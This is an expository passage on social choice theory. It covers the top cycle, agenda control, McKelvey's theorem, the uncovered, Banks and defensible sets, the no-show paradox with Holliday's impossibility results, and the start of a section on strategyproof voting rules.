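The top cycle conflicts with reinforcement and can also be very large. In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, it is {a,b,c,d}, even though all three voters prefer c to d. The top cycle can therefore contain Pareto-dominated alternatives.

The same construction can add any number of such alternatives. For example, we can drop e and replace d with 97 alternatives, which every voter ranks in the same order directly below c. Each of the 97 beats a by two votes to one, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats all 97 unanimously. Every alternative reaches every other, so the top cycle contains all 100. With probability 0.97, a fair lottery over it would pick an alternative that every voter ranks below c. One remedy is to take the top cycle of only the Pareto-optimal alternatives, which here is {a,b,c}.

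### Setting the agenda

The size of the top cycle matters most when someone controls the order of voting. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, distinguishes two procedures that legislatures use to choose from several alternatives. Under the amendment procedure, common in Britain and America, the first two alternatives face each other, the winner faces the third, and so on. Under the successive procedure, common in continental Europe, members vote on whether to accept each alternative in turn, until they accept one or only one remains. Voters are sincere if they support the option they prefer in each vote, and sophisticated if they work out where each option would lead.

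The political scientist Nicholas Miller showed in 1977 that an alternative can win under some agenda exactly when it belongs to the top cycle. In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, even d can win, although every voter prefers c to d. Sophisticated voters elect d when the successive procedure takes the alternatives in the order d, a, b, c, e.

1. If the voters reject d, a and b, the last vote is between c and e, and c wins.
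2. The vote on b is therefore really a choice between b and c, and b wins.
3. The vote on a is really a choice between a and b, and a wins.
4. The vote on d is really a choice between d and a, and d wins by two votes to one.

The voters accept d at once, although they all prefer c. This works because each alternative in the order beats the next. The orders abcde, bcdae and cdabe have the same property and elect a, b and c. Such orders are the Condorcet-admissible rankings. Every member of the top cycle comes first in one of them, so any member can be elected this way at any profile without majority ties. Sincere voters elect the same alternatives under the amendment procedure if the order is reversed. For example, under the order ecbad, c beats e, b beats c, a beats b, and d beats a.

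No agenda can elect an alternative outside the top cycle. An agenda amounts to a tree of majority votes, each between two outcomes. If either outcome is in the top cycle, so is the winner, because no alternative outside the top cycle beats one inside it. Since every alternative appears in the tree, the final winner is in the top cycle.

A chair who knows the majorities can therefore obtain any of a, b, c and d, but not e. If there is a Condorcet winner, the order makes no difference. Miller gives an example from the US Congress in the 1950s, where Adam Clayton Powell regularly proposed amendments banning racial discrimination to bills that gave federal money to the states. On school aid, most Northern Democrats preferred the amended bill, then the plain bill, then no bill. Southern Democrats preferred the plain bill, then no bill, then the amended bill. Republicans preferred no bill, then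 the amended bill, then the plain bill. No bloc had a majority, so the amended bill beat the plain bill, which beat no bill, which beat the amended bill. Sincere voters would adopt the amendment and then defeat the bill, although it would have passed without the amendment. Miller notes, however, that many of the historical cycles that political scientists have reported are disputed.

A chair who must use a balanced knockout, as in tennis, has less freedom. With eight alternatives, the winner must beat three others, while a member of the top cycle might beat only one. Suksompong, in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, reports that every Copeland winner can win under some bracket, but deciding whether a given alternative can win is NP-complete.

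### McKelvey's theorem

In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that the top cycle can include every possible policy. In his model, policies are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on defence, and each voter prefers policies closer to their ideal point. The result holds when no point is a median in every direction. In a plane, a point is such a median if every line through it has at most half of the ideal points strictly on each side. Without such a point, a sequence of policies leads from any policy to any other, and each policy in the sequence beats the one before it. The top cycle is then the whole space. McKelvey extended the result to more general preferences in 1979.

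For example, suppose three voters have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2.

1. Take any policy and reflect it in the line through two of the ideal points. The mirror image is exactly as far from those two voters as the original. A point just short of the mirror image is closer to both, so it beats the original by two votes to one. If the policy lies on the line, skip this vote.
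2. Repeat this with the three sides of the triangle in turn. By a standard fact of geometry, every six reflections shift the policy by 6 units in a fixed direction, and each vote can come as close to the exact reflection as we like. After sixty votes, the policy has moved about 60 units.
3. Once the policy is far enough away, any target y is closer to all three voters and beats it unanimously.

In two dimensions there is almost never a point that is a median in every direction, because such a point requires exact symmetry among the voters' ideal points. In one dimension the median voter's ideal point is a median, as Black found. Five voters in two dimensions have the required symmetry if one ideal point is at the centre and the other four form two pairs, with the two points in each pair directly opposite each other across the centre. Moving one of those four slightly off its line destroys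 the symmetry, and the top cycle becomes the whole plane. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, consider such symmetry highly unlikely in national elections.

The theorem shows that a path exists, not that a legislature would follow it. In the example, the path runs through policies that all three voters regard as terrible. For the chair to lead them along it, the voters must keep voting sincerely and nobody else may make a proposal. This was one reason to look for a smaller set of plausible outcomes.

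### The uncovered set

When there are no majority ties, x covers y if x beats y and every alternative that y beats. The uncovered set consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers. Fishburn's 1977 function gives the same set, which Miller independently proposed in 1980 under its present name.

In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, d beats only a and e, and c beats a, d and e, so c covers d. Every other alternative covers e, and nothing covers a, b or c, so the uncovered set is {a,b,c}.

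Miller proved that the uncovered set never contains a Pareto-dominated alternative. Suppose every voter prefers x to y, and y beats z. Each voter in the majority for y over z also prefers x to z, so x beats z. Hence x covers y.

The top cycle contains the alternatives that reach every other through a chain of majority wins, and the uncovered set contains those that do so in at most two steps. If y is uncovered and x beats y, then x fails to beat some z that y beats, so y beats z and z beats x. If x covers y, there is no such z, and y cannot reach x within two steps. Here d is covered because it needs three steps to reach c, through a and b. In the policy space, the two-step limit keeps the uncovered set near the centre. McKelvey showed in 1986 that if r is the radius of the smallest circle that touches every median line, the uncovered set lies within 4r of that circle's centre.

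Brandt and colleagues report a theorem of Felix Brandt and Christian Geist from 2014, which makes the uncovered set the boundary for Pareto optimality. On tournaments, a neutral majoritarian rule is Pareto-optimal if and only if it refines the uncovered set. Miller's argument proves one direction. For the other, suppose x covers y in some tournament. Adapting McGarvey's construction gives an electorate with the same majorities in which every voter ranks x above y:

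- Any other alternative z beats both x and y, loses to both, or loses to x and beats y. For each z, add two voters who rank these three in the matching order, zxy, xyz or xzy. One puts the three at the top and the other puts them at the bottom, and the two rank the remaining alternatives in opposite orders.
- For each pair that does not include x or y, add McGarvey's two voters, but keep x directly above y on both ballots.

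A Pareto-optimal rule must reject y in this electorate. If the rule is also majoritarian, it must reject y in every electorate with the same majority relation, even if some voters prefer y to x. For example, if the second voter swaps c and d, the ballots become abcde, dcabe, bcdae. The second voter now ranks d first, so nothing Pareto-dominates d. But no majority has changed, so a Pareto-optimal majoritarian rule must still reject d.

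### The Banks set and other refinements

Jeffrey Banks identified in 1985 the alternatives that can win under the amendment procedure when voters are sophisticated. They form a smaller set than the top cycle. The winner for a given agenda is the last alternative kept when we go through the agenda from last to first, keeping each alternative that beats all those already kept. With the order e, c, b, a, d, we keep d, reject a because it loses to d, keep b, and reject c and e because both lose to b. So b wins, whereas sincere voters would have elected d. When b faces a, the first voter prefers a but foresees that a would lose to d, so votes for b.

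The kept alternatives form a chain without cycles, and every other alternative loses to at least one of them. The Banks set therefore contains every alternative that heads a cycle-free set whose members are not all beaten by the same outside alternative. In our profile, a heads {a,b}, b heads {b,c} and c heads {a,c}, and no alternative beats both members of any of these pairs. Alternative d can head only sets drawn from a, d and e, and c beats all three. The Banks set is {a,b,c}.

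The Banks set lies inside the uncovered set, and the two can differ only when there are at least seven alternatives. In the smallest example, a, b and c form a cycle and all beat d, which beats e, f and g. These last three form a second cycle, in which e beats f, f beats g and g beats e. Between the two cycles, e beats a, f beats b and g beats c, while a, b and c win all the other comparisons. Alternative d reaches a, b and c in two steps, so it is uncovered. But any cycle-free set in which d beats every other member contains at most two of e, f and g, and one of a, b and c beats the whole set. The Banks set therefore excludes d and is {a,b,c}.

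Two other refinements are Bhaskar Dutta's minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. The minimal covering set is the smallest set such that any outside alternative, if added by itself, would be covered by a member of the set. The bipartisan set comes from a game in which two parties each propose an alternative without knowing the other's choice, and the one the majority prefers wins. It contains the alternatives that the parties sometimes propose in equilibrium.

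### What the smaller sets give up

By Bordes's theorem, all these refinements violate the condition β⁺. Another fault of the uncovered set and the Banks set is that withdrawing a losing alternative can change the choice. With the ballots abcde, ebcda and daceb, a covers e and no other alternative is covered, so the uncovered set is {a,b,c,d}. It includes c only because c beats e, which beats b. If e withdraws, b covers c and the uncovered set shrinks to {a,b,d}. The Banks set changes in the same way, and the choice under Copeland's rule changes from {a} to {a,b}. Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, calls the property they violate the strong superset property. The same condition appeared as Nash independence in the extensions of May's theorem.

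| Rule | abcde, cdabe, bcdae | abcde, ebcda, daceb | Unchanged when losers withdraw | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | {a,b,c,d} | {a,b,c,d,e} | yes | linear time |
| Uncovered set | {a,b,c} | {a,b,c,d} | no | polynomial time |
| Banks set | {a,b,c} | {a,b,c,d} | no | NP-complete |
| Copeland | {b,c} | {a} | no | linear time |
| Minimal covering set | {a,b,c} | {a,b,d} | yes | polynomial time |
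| Bipartisan set | {a,b,c} | {a,b,d} | yes | polynomial time |

Finding all members of the Banks set is computationally hard. One run of the procedure above finds one member quickly, but different orders give different members, and there may be a huge number of orders to try. Brandt and colleagues report that the problem remains NP-complete with only five voters.

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set seem the best compromise because they are Pareto-optimal, quick to compute and unaffected by the removal of losers. But independence of losers limits how selective a rule can be. Suksompong describes a slightly stronger condition, stability, under which a set is chosen from each of two groups of alternatives exactly when it is chosen from their union. Any stable rule must select at least half of the alternatives on average when all tournaments are equally likely. The bipartisan set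 reaches this minimum when the number of alternatives is odd.

### How often there is a Condorcet winner

These differences matter only when there is no Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella studied post-election surveys for 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,700 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings. They found a majority cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters.

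They also drew 10,000 random resamples of the respondents in each election. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no resample had such a cycle. Their method assumes that voters rank an unrated party last, but giving it the median rating instead made no real difference. But they cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found that most had no strict Condorcet winner, although every one had a party that no other beat. Cycles are rare in both studies, but the results differ on how often one party beats all the others.

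Other data give similar results. Seedig (2015), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, examined 354 tournaments from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found a Condorcet winner in all but nine. In those nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, even with 242 alternatives. Seedig also reports that top cycles in real data very rarely contain more than three alternatives. Andrew Myers, who runs an online polling service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and 98.8% of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*. For political elections, a summary of research by the Center for Effective Government attributes the pattern to voters' preferences mostly following a left-right spectrum, which is close to Black's condition of single-peaked preferences.

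### Why random tournaments suggest the opposite

Results on random tournaments suggest that the top cycle is useless. If every majority is decided by a fair coin toss, a given alternative beats all m − 1 others with probability 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. At most one alternative can do so, so the probability of a Condorcet winner is m/2ᵐ⁻¹. The top cycle excludes something only if some group of k alternatives beats all the others, which has probability 1/2ᵏ⁽ᵐ⁻ᵏ⁾ for any given group. The probability that this happens for some group is at most the sum over all groups, which is less than 0.0001 for 20 alternatives. The uncovered set and the Banks set also include every alternative in almost all large random tournaments.

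The figures are quite different when voters' rankings are drawn at random. The table uses Miller's figures for a very large electorate in which each voter is equally likely to have any ranking.

| Alternatives | Condorcet winner, random majorities | Condorcet winner, random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.01 | about 0.5 |
| 50 | practically 0 | about 0.15 |

Majorities that come from rankings are not independent, because an alternative that beats one rival probably ranks high on many ballots and so is more likely to beat the next. Even random rankings are a pessimistic assumption, since they give every alternative equal support on average and so make every contest close. Miller calls random rankings a worst case and notes that even a slight tendency towards single-peaked preferences makes cycles much less likely.

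Saile and Suksompong (2019), in *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments*, proved that the top cycle almost certainly includes every alternative in a large tournament even when the probability of winning differs from pair to pair, provided the weaker side's chance is never too small. That chance can shrink as m grows, as long as it does so more slowly than 1/m. The same holds for the uncovered set if the chance shrinks more slowly than √(log m/m). The result is less relevant to elections than it appears, because it assumes independent majorities and a very large number of alternatives.

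Seedig simulated the preferences of 51 voters over 5 to 30 alternatives, with 100 runs for each setting. The preferences came from several models, including random rankings, voters located in a policy space, and voters who tend to copy each other. With ten or more alternatives and realistic settings for the ranking-based models, every rule studied except the top cycle and the Condorcet rule excluded at least 75% of the alternatives on average. The top cycle was almost as unselective as the Condorcet rule. So in these simulations the top cycle usually contained either a single alternative or nearly all of them, whereas in real data it was small even when it contained more than one.

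The data on elections may not apply to legislatures, where members can invent new alternatives. Suppose three members must divide ten units of money. The division (3,3,4) loses to (4,4,2), which loses to (2,5,3), which loses to (3,3,4), each time by two votes to one. Miller expects cycles to be likely or even inevitable in such decisions. But cycles can rarely be detected from parliamentary votes, which give too little information about members' full rankings, so nobody knows how often cycles occur in legislatures, where the order of voting matters most.

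## Adding voters: the no-show paradox, 1988 to 2026

Condorcet's principle causes problems when a single voter joins an electorate, as well as when two electorates merge. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that if a rule always elects exactly one alternative, and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, then with four or more alternatives and enough voters, a voter will sometimes get a better result by staying at home. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams had found the same fault in instant runoff in 1983 and called it the no-show paradox.

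### Participation and Moulin's theorem

Let R − i be the profile R without voter i's ballot. A single-valued rule f satisfies participation if, for every R and every voter i in it, either f(R) = f(R − i) or voter i prefers f(R) to f(R − i). Scoring rules satisfy participation if a fixed order of the alternatives breaks ties. A new ballot with x above y gives x at least as many points as y, so it cannot help y overtake x. Moulin gives examples showing that neither participation nor reinforcement implies the other.

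With three alternatives, participation and Condorcet consistency are compatible, because minimax with a fixed order for ties satisfies both. Minimax elects the alternative with the highest score, where an alternative's score is its smallest margin over any rival. A new ballot xyz raises x's score by 1, lowers z's by 1, and either raises or lowers y's by 1. If x was winning, it still wins. If y was winning, z cannot overtake it. If z was winning, the new voter cannot do worse.

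This argument fails with four alternatives. A new ballot wxyz lowers x's score if x's worst result is against w, and raises y's score if y's worst result is against z. The voter may therefore cause x to lose to y, despite preferring x.

Moulin's proof that every other single-valued rule fails too needed 25 voters, and a later one needed 21. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found that the exact number is 12. Their proof relies on two consequences of participation. The winner cannot change when a voter who ranks it first joins, or when a voter who ranks it last leaves. Start with ten voters:

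- 2 voters: abdc
- 2 voters: dcab
- 3 voters: bdca
- 3 voters: cabd

Swapping a with d and b with c gives the same ten ballots, so it is enough to find a contradiction when the rule elects a or b. The same argument with the alternatives swapped covers c and d.

1. Add two abcd voters, which makes twelve. The rule must still elect a or b.
2. Suppose it elects a. Remove two bdca voters, who rank a last, and add an acdb voter, who ranks a first. The rule must still elect a, but c now beats each of the others by 6 votes to 5.
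3. So the rule elects b after step 1. Remove a dcab voter, who ranks b last, and b still wins. Then remove two cabd voters. They rank b third, so the rule must now elect b or d.
4. If it elects b, add two badc voters. The rule must still elect b, but a is now the Condorcet winner.
5. If it elects d, remove one abcd voter and add three dcba voters. The rule must still elect d, but b is now the Condorcet winner.

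If there are more alternatives, every voter can rank the extra ones at the bottom. With only one voter, a Condorcet-consistent rule does not elect an extra alternative, and by participation, adding more such voters cannot cause one to be elected.

To show that 12 is the minimum, Brandt and colleagues wrote a logical formula that has a solution exactly when a suitable rule exists, and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for such solutions. Covering every profile would have taken more than 400 billion variables for just seven voters, so they first considered only pairwise rules. For up to eleven voters and four alternatives, the solver found a rule that satisfies both conditions and always chooses a Pareto-optimal member of the top cycle. The rule is a table with 1,204,215 entries, one for each possible set of majority margins, and 99.8% of the entries are minimax winners. For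 twelve voters there was no solution, and the contradiction used only 10 of the 24 possible rankings. A second search over those rankings gave a proof that covers all rules, not just pairwise ones.

Familiar rules violate participation with fewer voters. Any rule that always picks a minimax winner does so with seven voters, and any rule that always picks a Kemeny winner does so with four. For Kemeny's rule, an example is four voters with the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. All four alternatives are Kemeny winners, so suppose the rule picks d. If the abcd voter stays at home, the only best ranking is cdab, and c wins, which that voter prefers to d. Whichever alternative the rule picks, some voter can gain by staying at home in the same way.

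### Positive and negative involvement

A rule that returns a set needs a different condition because voters must compare sets. Brandt and colleagues consider optimists, who compare two sets by their best members, and pessimists, who compare them by their worst. The table gives the exact bounds for four alternatives.

| Participation for | Possible up to | Impossible from |
|---|---|---|
| Single winners | 11 voters | 12 voters |
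| Optimists | 16 voters | 17 voters |
| Pessimists | 13 voters | 14 voters |
| Optimists and pessimists | 11 voters | 12 voters |

Two other conditions can be stated without comparing sets. An SCC satisfies positive involvement if a winning alternative x still wins when a voter who ranks x first joins. It satisfies negative involvement if a losing alternative x still loses when a voter who ranks x last joins.

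Holliday and Pacuit (2021) argue in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* that positive involvement is easier to defend than participation. Participation applies to any voter who ranks x above y, even one who ranks some z above both. Such a ballot strengthens z against x, and z may be a serious threat to x but not to y, so it is not obvious that x should stay ahead of y. Positive involvement concerns only voters who rank x first. Their ballots strengthen x against every rival, so there is no similar reason for x to lose. Instant runoff violates participation, but it satisfies positive involvement because a ballot counts for its first choice until that alternative is eliminated.

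Minimax satisfies both involvement conditions because a ballot that ranks x first raises x's score by 1 and no other score by more than 1, and a ballot that ranks x last lowers x's score by 1 and no other score by more than 1. Pérez (2001), in *The Strong No Show Paradoxes are a common flaw in Condorcet voting correspondences*, found that minimax and Young's rule were the only Condorcet-consistent SCCs in the literature that satisfied at least one of the conditions. Young's rule satisfies only negative involvement.

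*Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* proves that, with four or more alternatives and voters who may be indifferent, every Condorcet-consistent rule, including minimax, violates stronger versions of both conditions. These versions also cover alternatives that the new voter ranks joint first or joint last.

### The top cycle and the defensible set

The top cycle violates positive involvement. Suppose six voters submit abc, three submit bca and six submit cab. Then a beats b by a margin of 9, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 3, so the top cycle is {a,b,c}. If four more voters submit bac, a beats b by 5 and c by 1, and the top cycle becomes {a}, so b drops out despite gaining four first places. After the first three of these voters join, a and c are tied and the top cycle is still {a,b,c}, so the fourth voter alone causes b to drop out.

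The same ballots are a counterexample for every Condorcet-consistent dominant set rule. Such a rule must choose a set containing a, b and c before the four voters arrive, and {a} afterwards.

It is less clear that the four voters are worse off. If a fair lottery decides among the chosen alternatives, voting gives them their second choice, a, for certain instead of a one-in-three chance of each alternative. Those who value a above the midpoint between their values for b and c will prefer this. Holliday and Pacuit accept that voters in such cases may be glad they voted, but they object that the rule responds perversely to extra support, which would be a fault even if everyone always voted sincerely.

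The example follows a general pattern, which Moulin used in his proof and Pérez stated for SCCs. Holliday (2024), in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, describes it with the defensible set. An alternative x is defensible if, for every alternative y, there is some z with

g(z,y) ≥ g(y,x).

An alternative x is defensible if, whenever a majority wants to replace x by some y, at least as large a majority would want to replace y by some z. In the example, a and c are defensible. Alternative b is not, because a beats b by 9 and nothing beats a by more than 3.

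By the central lemma, a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies positive involvement chooses only defensible alternatives. Suppose such a rule chooses an alternative x that is not defensible. Then some y beats x by a larger margin than any alternative beats y.

1. Let k be the largest margin of any other alternative over y. If k were negative, y would be the Condorcet winner and the rule could not choose x. So k is at least 0.
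2. With strict rankings, the margins are all odd or all even, and two different margins differ by at least 2. So y beats x by at least k + 2.
3. Add k + 1 voters who rank x first and y second. By positive involvement, the rule still chooses x.
4. The margin of y over x has fallen by k + 1, so it is still at least 1. The margin of y over every other alternative has risen by k + 1 from at least −k, so it is also at least 1. Hence y is the Condorcet winner, and the rule cannot choose x.

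If voters may be indifferent, a profile can have both odd and even margins, so the lemma needs the separate assumption that any two unequal margins differ by more than 1.

In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, the defensible set is {a,b,c}. It excludes d because c beats d by 3 and nothing beats c by more than 1. If two more voters rank d first and c second, c becomes the Condorcet winner, which is a further argument against including d.

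The defensible set is Condorcet-consistent. It also satisfies positive involvement, because a new ballot with x first lowers g(y,x) by 1 and g(z,y) by at most 1. By the lemma, it is therefore the largest possible choice set for a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies positive involvement. Kasper, Peters and Vermeulen (2019), in *Condorcet Consistency and the strong no show paradoxes*, identify the largest such SCC that also satisfies negative involvement, and with strict rankings this is again the defensible set.

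The defensible set is much smaller than the top cycle. For four alternatives with no two majority margins equal, Holliday lists all 1,920 combinations of which alternatives beat which and how the margins rank by size. Across these, the top cycle has 2.4 members on average, the defensible set 1.4 and Split Cycle 1.05, while minimax always returns one. However, the lemma gives only a necessary condition. Schulze's rule and ranked pairs always choose defensible alternatives but still violate positive involvement.

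### Which rules pass

Split Cycle is the best-known Condorcet-consistent rule, apart from minimax, that satisfies positive involvement. Under Split Cycle, y defeats x if its margin over x exceeds the strength of every chain from x to y. Suppose x is undefeated and a new voter ranks it first. The margin of any y over x falls by 1, while the strength of a chain from x to y falls by at most 1, so x remains undefeated.

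The argument fails for Schulze's rule, which compares chains in both directions. The new ballot weakens the last step of a chain from y to x, but the chain's weakest step may be an earlier one, which the ballot may strengthen. The chain from y to x can then get stronger while the chain from x to y gets weaker.

Copeland's, Baldwin's, Black's, Dodgson's and Kemeny's rules also violate positive involvement, as do the uncovered set and Stable Voting.

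### Holliday's impossibility theorems

Minimax can elect a Condorcet loser, and Split Cycle often leaves ties that no single voter can break. Holliday asked whether any rule could avoid both faults and keep the merits of the two rules. A rule is resolvable if, whenever several alternatives tie, adding one ballot can make any of them the sole winner. This condition is meant to ensure that ties happen only by coincidence. The top cycle is not resolvable. If there are three alternatives and they form a cycle with margins of 3 or more, no single ballot changes any majority, so all three remain tied.

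| Rule | Condorcet-consistent | Never elects a Condorcet loser | Positive involvement | Resolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leximin | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Top cycle | yes | yes | no | no |

Leximin is minimax with ties broken by the second-worst margin, then the third-worst, and so on. Minimax itself is resolvable only if voters may submit rankings with ties.

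In 2024 Holliday proved that no rule has all four properties if its choice depends only on the order of the margins by size, as it does under minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle. The proof needs only four alternatives. He left open whether a rule of some other kind could succeed. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement and resolvability*, settled the question: with five alternatives, no rule has all four properties. The proof starts from a profile P₁ with 219 voters:

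- 69 voters: daceb
- 64 voters: ebacd
- 46 voters: bcaed
- 20 voters: cdeba
- 18 voters: dbace
- 2 voters: edcba

Four changes to this profile produce the others.

| Profile | Change from the previous profile | Voters | Defensible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | – | 219 | {a,d} |
| P₂ | add 26 adbec | 245 | not needed |
| P₃ | remove 7 daceb | 238 | {b,d} |
| P₄ | add 23 bdeac | 261 | not needed |
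| P₅ | remove 7 dbace | 254 | {d} |

Suppose a rule has all four properties.

1. In P₁ the rule must choose from {a,d}, but d is the Condorcet loser, so a wins alone.
2. P₂ adds voters who rank a first, so a still wins. If it ties with others, add one ballot that makes it the sole winner, and keep that ballot in all later profiles.
3. If d won in P₃, it would also win in P₂, which has seven more voters who rank d first. But a is the sole winner there. So d loses in P₃, and b wins alone.
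4. P₄ adds voters who rank b first, so b still wins. Again, add one ballot if necessary to make it the sole winner, and keep it.
5. In P₅ only d is defensible, so d wins. Then d must also win in P₄, which has seven more voters who rank d first. But b is the sole winner there, which is a contradiction.

The extra ballots do not affect the defensible sets, because distinct margins differ by at least 4 in P₃ and at least 6 in P₅, and each extra ballot changes a margin by only 1.

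The theorem still holds if resolvability is relaxed to let up to n extra voters break a tie, because replacing every voter in the proof by n identical ones gives the same contradiction. It also holds with negative involvement in place of positive involvement. Another version replaces the ban on electing Condorcet losers with independence of clones, which requires that adding or removing near-copies of an alternative not affect whether the others win.

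A good reason to accept Split Cycle is that an SCC only produces a shortlist, so ties don't matter. But choosing from the shortlist by lottery does not remove the conflict. Holliday points out that if a lottery always elects Condorcet winners and never elects Condorcet losers, adding a ballot that ranks x first must sometimes reduce x's chance of winning.

With three alternatives, leximin has all four properties. Holliday's 2026 paper leaves open the case of exactly four alternatives when the rule may use more than the order of the margins.

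### Three alternatives

Brandt and colleagues prove that, with three alternatives, every homogeneous, Condorcet-consistent SCC that satisfies optimistic participation must refine minimax, so these conditions nearly determine the rule.

A nine-voter example shows the main step. Four voters rank the candidates abc, two rank them bca and three rank them cab, so a beats b by 5 votes, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1. Minimax elects a, but c is also defensible. Suppose the rule chooses c.

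1. Double the electorate. By homogeneity the rule still chooses c, and the margins are 10, 6 and 2.
2. Add three bca voters. Now a beats b by 7, b beats c by 9 and c beats a by 5.
3. Only a is defensible, so the rule must return {a}. This is the last choice of the three new voters, although c was among the winners before they joined. One of them would have done better by abstaining.

Minimax, leximin and Nanson's original rule satisfy optimistic participation for three alternatives. So do the many rules that coincide with minimax in this case, such as Kemeny's and Schulze's. Leximin is the only homogeneous, neutral and pairwise Condorcet-consistent rule that also satisfies positive responsiveness, the condition from May's theorem.

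The strict version of Nanson's rule fails, so it matters whether the rule removes alternatives with exactly the average score. With two voters each for acb, bac and cba, the majorities form a cycle with equal margins, and both versions return all three alternatives. If a voter with the ranking cab joins, the Borda scores are 8 for c, 7 for a and 6 for b, with an average of 7. The original rule removes a and b and elects c. The strict version removes only b, and a then beats c by 4 votes to 3, so the new voter's favourite is no longer among the winners.

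These results make minimax the natural choice for three alternatives if participation matters most. They also imply that participation conflicts with the top cycle, which returns all three alternatives whenever there is a majority cycle. Someone who thinks the size of a majority should not count can reject participation, but needs a reason to do so.

### How often the paradox occurs

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions Using Ehrhart Theory*, measured the percentage of profiles in which some voter would gain by abstaining, using exact calculations for small cases and simulations for larger ones. They broke ties alphabetically. The table gives the highest percentage they found across all the numbers of voters they considered.

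| Rule | 4 alternatives, random rankings | 30 alternatives, random rankings | 30 alternatives, voters in a policy space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 1.0 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Nanson | 3.6 | 34.9 | 2.4 |
| Baldwin | 3.9 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| Black | 3.9 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Copeland | 7.0 | 31.2 | 4.3 |

Black's rule does well with 30 random alternatives only because there is rarely a Condorcet winner, so it nearly always uses Borda scores. For a fixed number of alternatives, the frequency of the paradox falls towards zero as the electorate grows. Of 315 PrefLib profiles, only four allowed a voter to gain by abstaining under any of the rules tested, and none did under minimax.

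A defender of Condorcet's principle can therefore say that the paradox is too rare to matter. The argument is strongest for rules such as minimax, which always choose an unbeaten alternative if there is one. Under these rules, no single voter can gain by abstaining when there is a Condorcet winner x, because without that voter's ballot x still beats everything the voter prefers to it and loses to nothing else. Since most real elections seem to have a Condorcet winner, a voter can rarely gain by abstaining.

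Holliday and Pacuit think a low frequency of violations proves little. One voter rarely affects a large election, so violations would be rare even under a very bad rule. They compare the chance that new voters who rank a winner x first make x lose with the chance that new voters with any ranking make x lose. The first chance is zero under a rule that satisfies positive involvement. In their simulations, the ratio of the first chance to the second was surprisingly high for several rules, with the top cycle among the worst, and the ratio rose with the number of alternatives. They also suggest that even a rare violation may indicate that the rule picks winners on a mistaken principle. That argument has force against the top cycle, which ignores the size of majorities.

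If preferences are single-peaked, an unbeaten alternative always exists, and a rule that always elects one avoids the paradox. Suppose the rule elects a. If some voters who prefer b to a stay at home, a beats b, so b cannot win. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin 2026) extends this result to single-crossing preferences, where the voters rather than the alternatives have a natural order.

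Instant runoff has no such protection. If voters at the left end stay at home, their favourite may drop out early and its remaining votes go to its neighbour, which can then win instead of an alternative further to the right. Mohsin placed five alternatives at random on a line 100,000 times, and one version of this sequence was possible in about 1% of cases.

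## Strategic voting and the characterisation of the top cycle, 1976 to 2026

Voters who cannot gain by staying at home may still gain by submitting a false ranking. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a better outcome by doing so. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if there are at least three alternatives and each of them wins at some profile, the only strategyproof rules with a single winner are dictatorships, which always elect one particular voter's favourite.

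When three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, any Condorcet-consistent rule that elects a single winner can be manipulated. Suppose the rule elects a. The bca voter, who ranks a last, can report cba instead. Then c beats both rivals by two votes to one and wins, and this voter prefers c to a. If the rule elects b, the cab voter can report acb and get a. If it elects c, the abc voter can report bac and get b.

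This argument depends on the rule choosing one winner, which no anonymous and neutral rule can do at this profile. If the rule returns all three alternatives, the bca voter's lie changes the choice set from {a,b,c} to {c}. The lie removes the voter's last choice but also their favourite, so it is not clearly an improvement. Brandt and Lederer quote Peter Gärdenfors, who in 1976 called the restriction to single winners "rather restrictive and unnatural". Set-valued rules can avoid the impossibility in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, depending on how voters compare sets.

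### Profiles with a Condorcet winner

One can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by restricting the profiles. In *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule* (2003), Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly considered only profiles of strict rankings that have a Condorcet winner. They showed that, for an odd number of voters and at least three alternatives, electing the Condorcet winner is the only strategyproof rule on these profiles that is not a dictatorship and can elect every alternative.

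This rule is strategyproof. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and a voter prefers y. The voter's honest ballot already ranks y above x, so no other ballot can reduce the margin of x over y. Since x still beats y, y cannot become the Condorcet winner.

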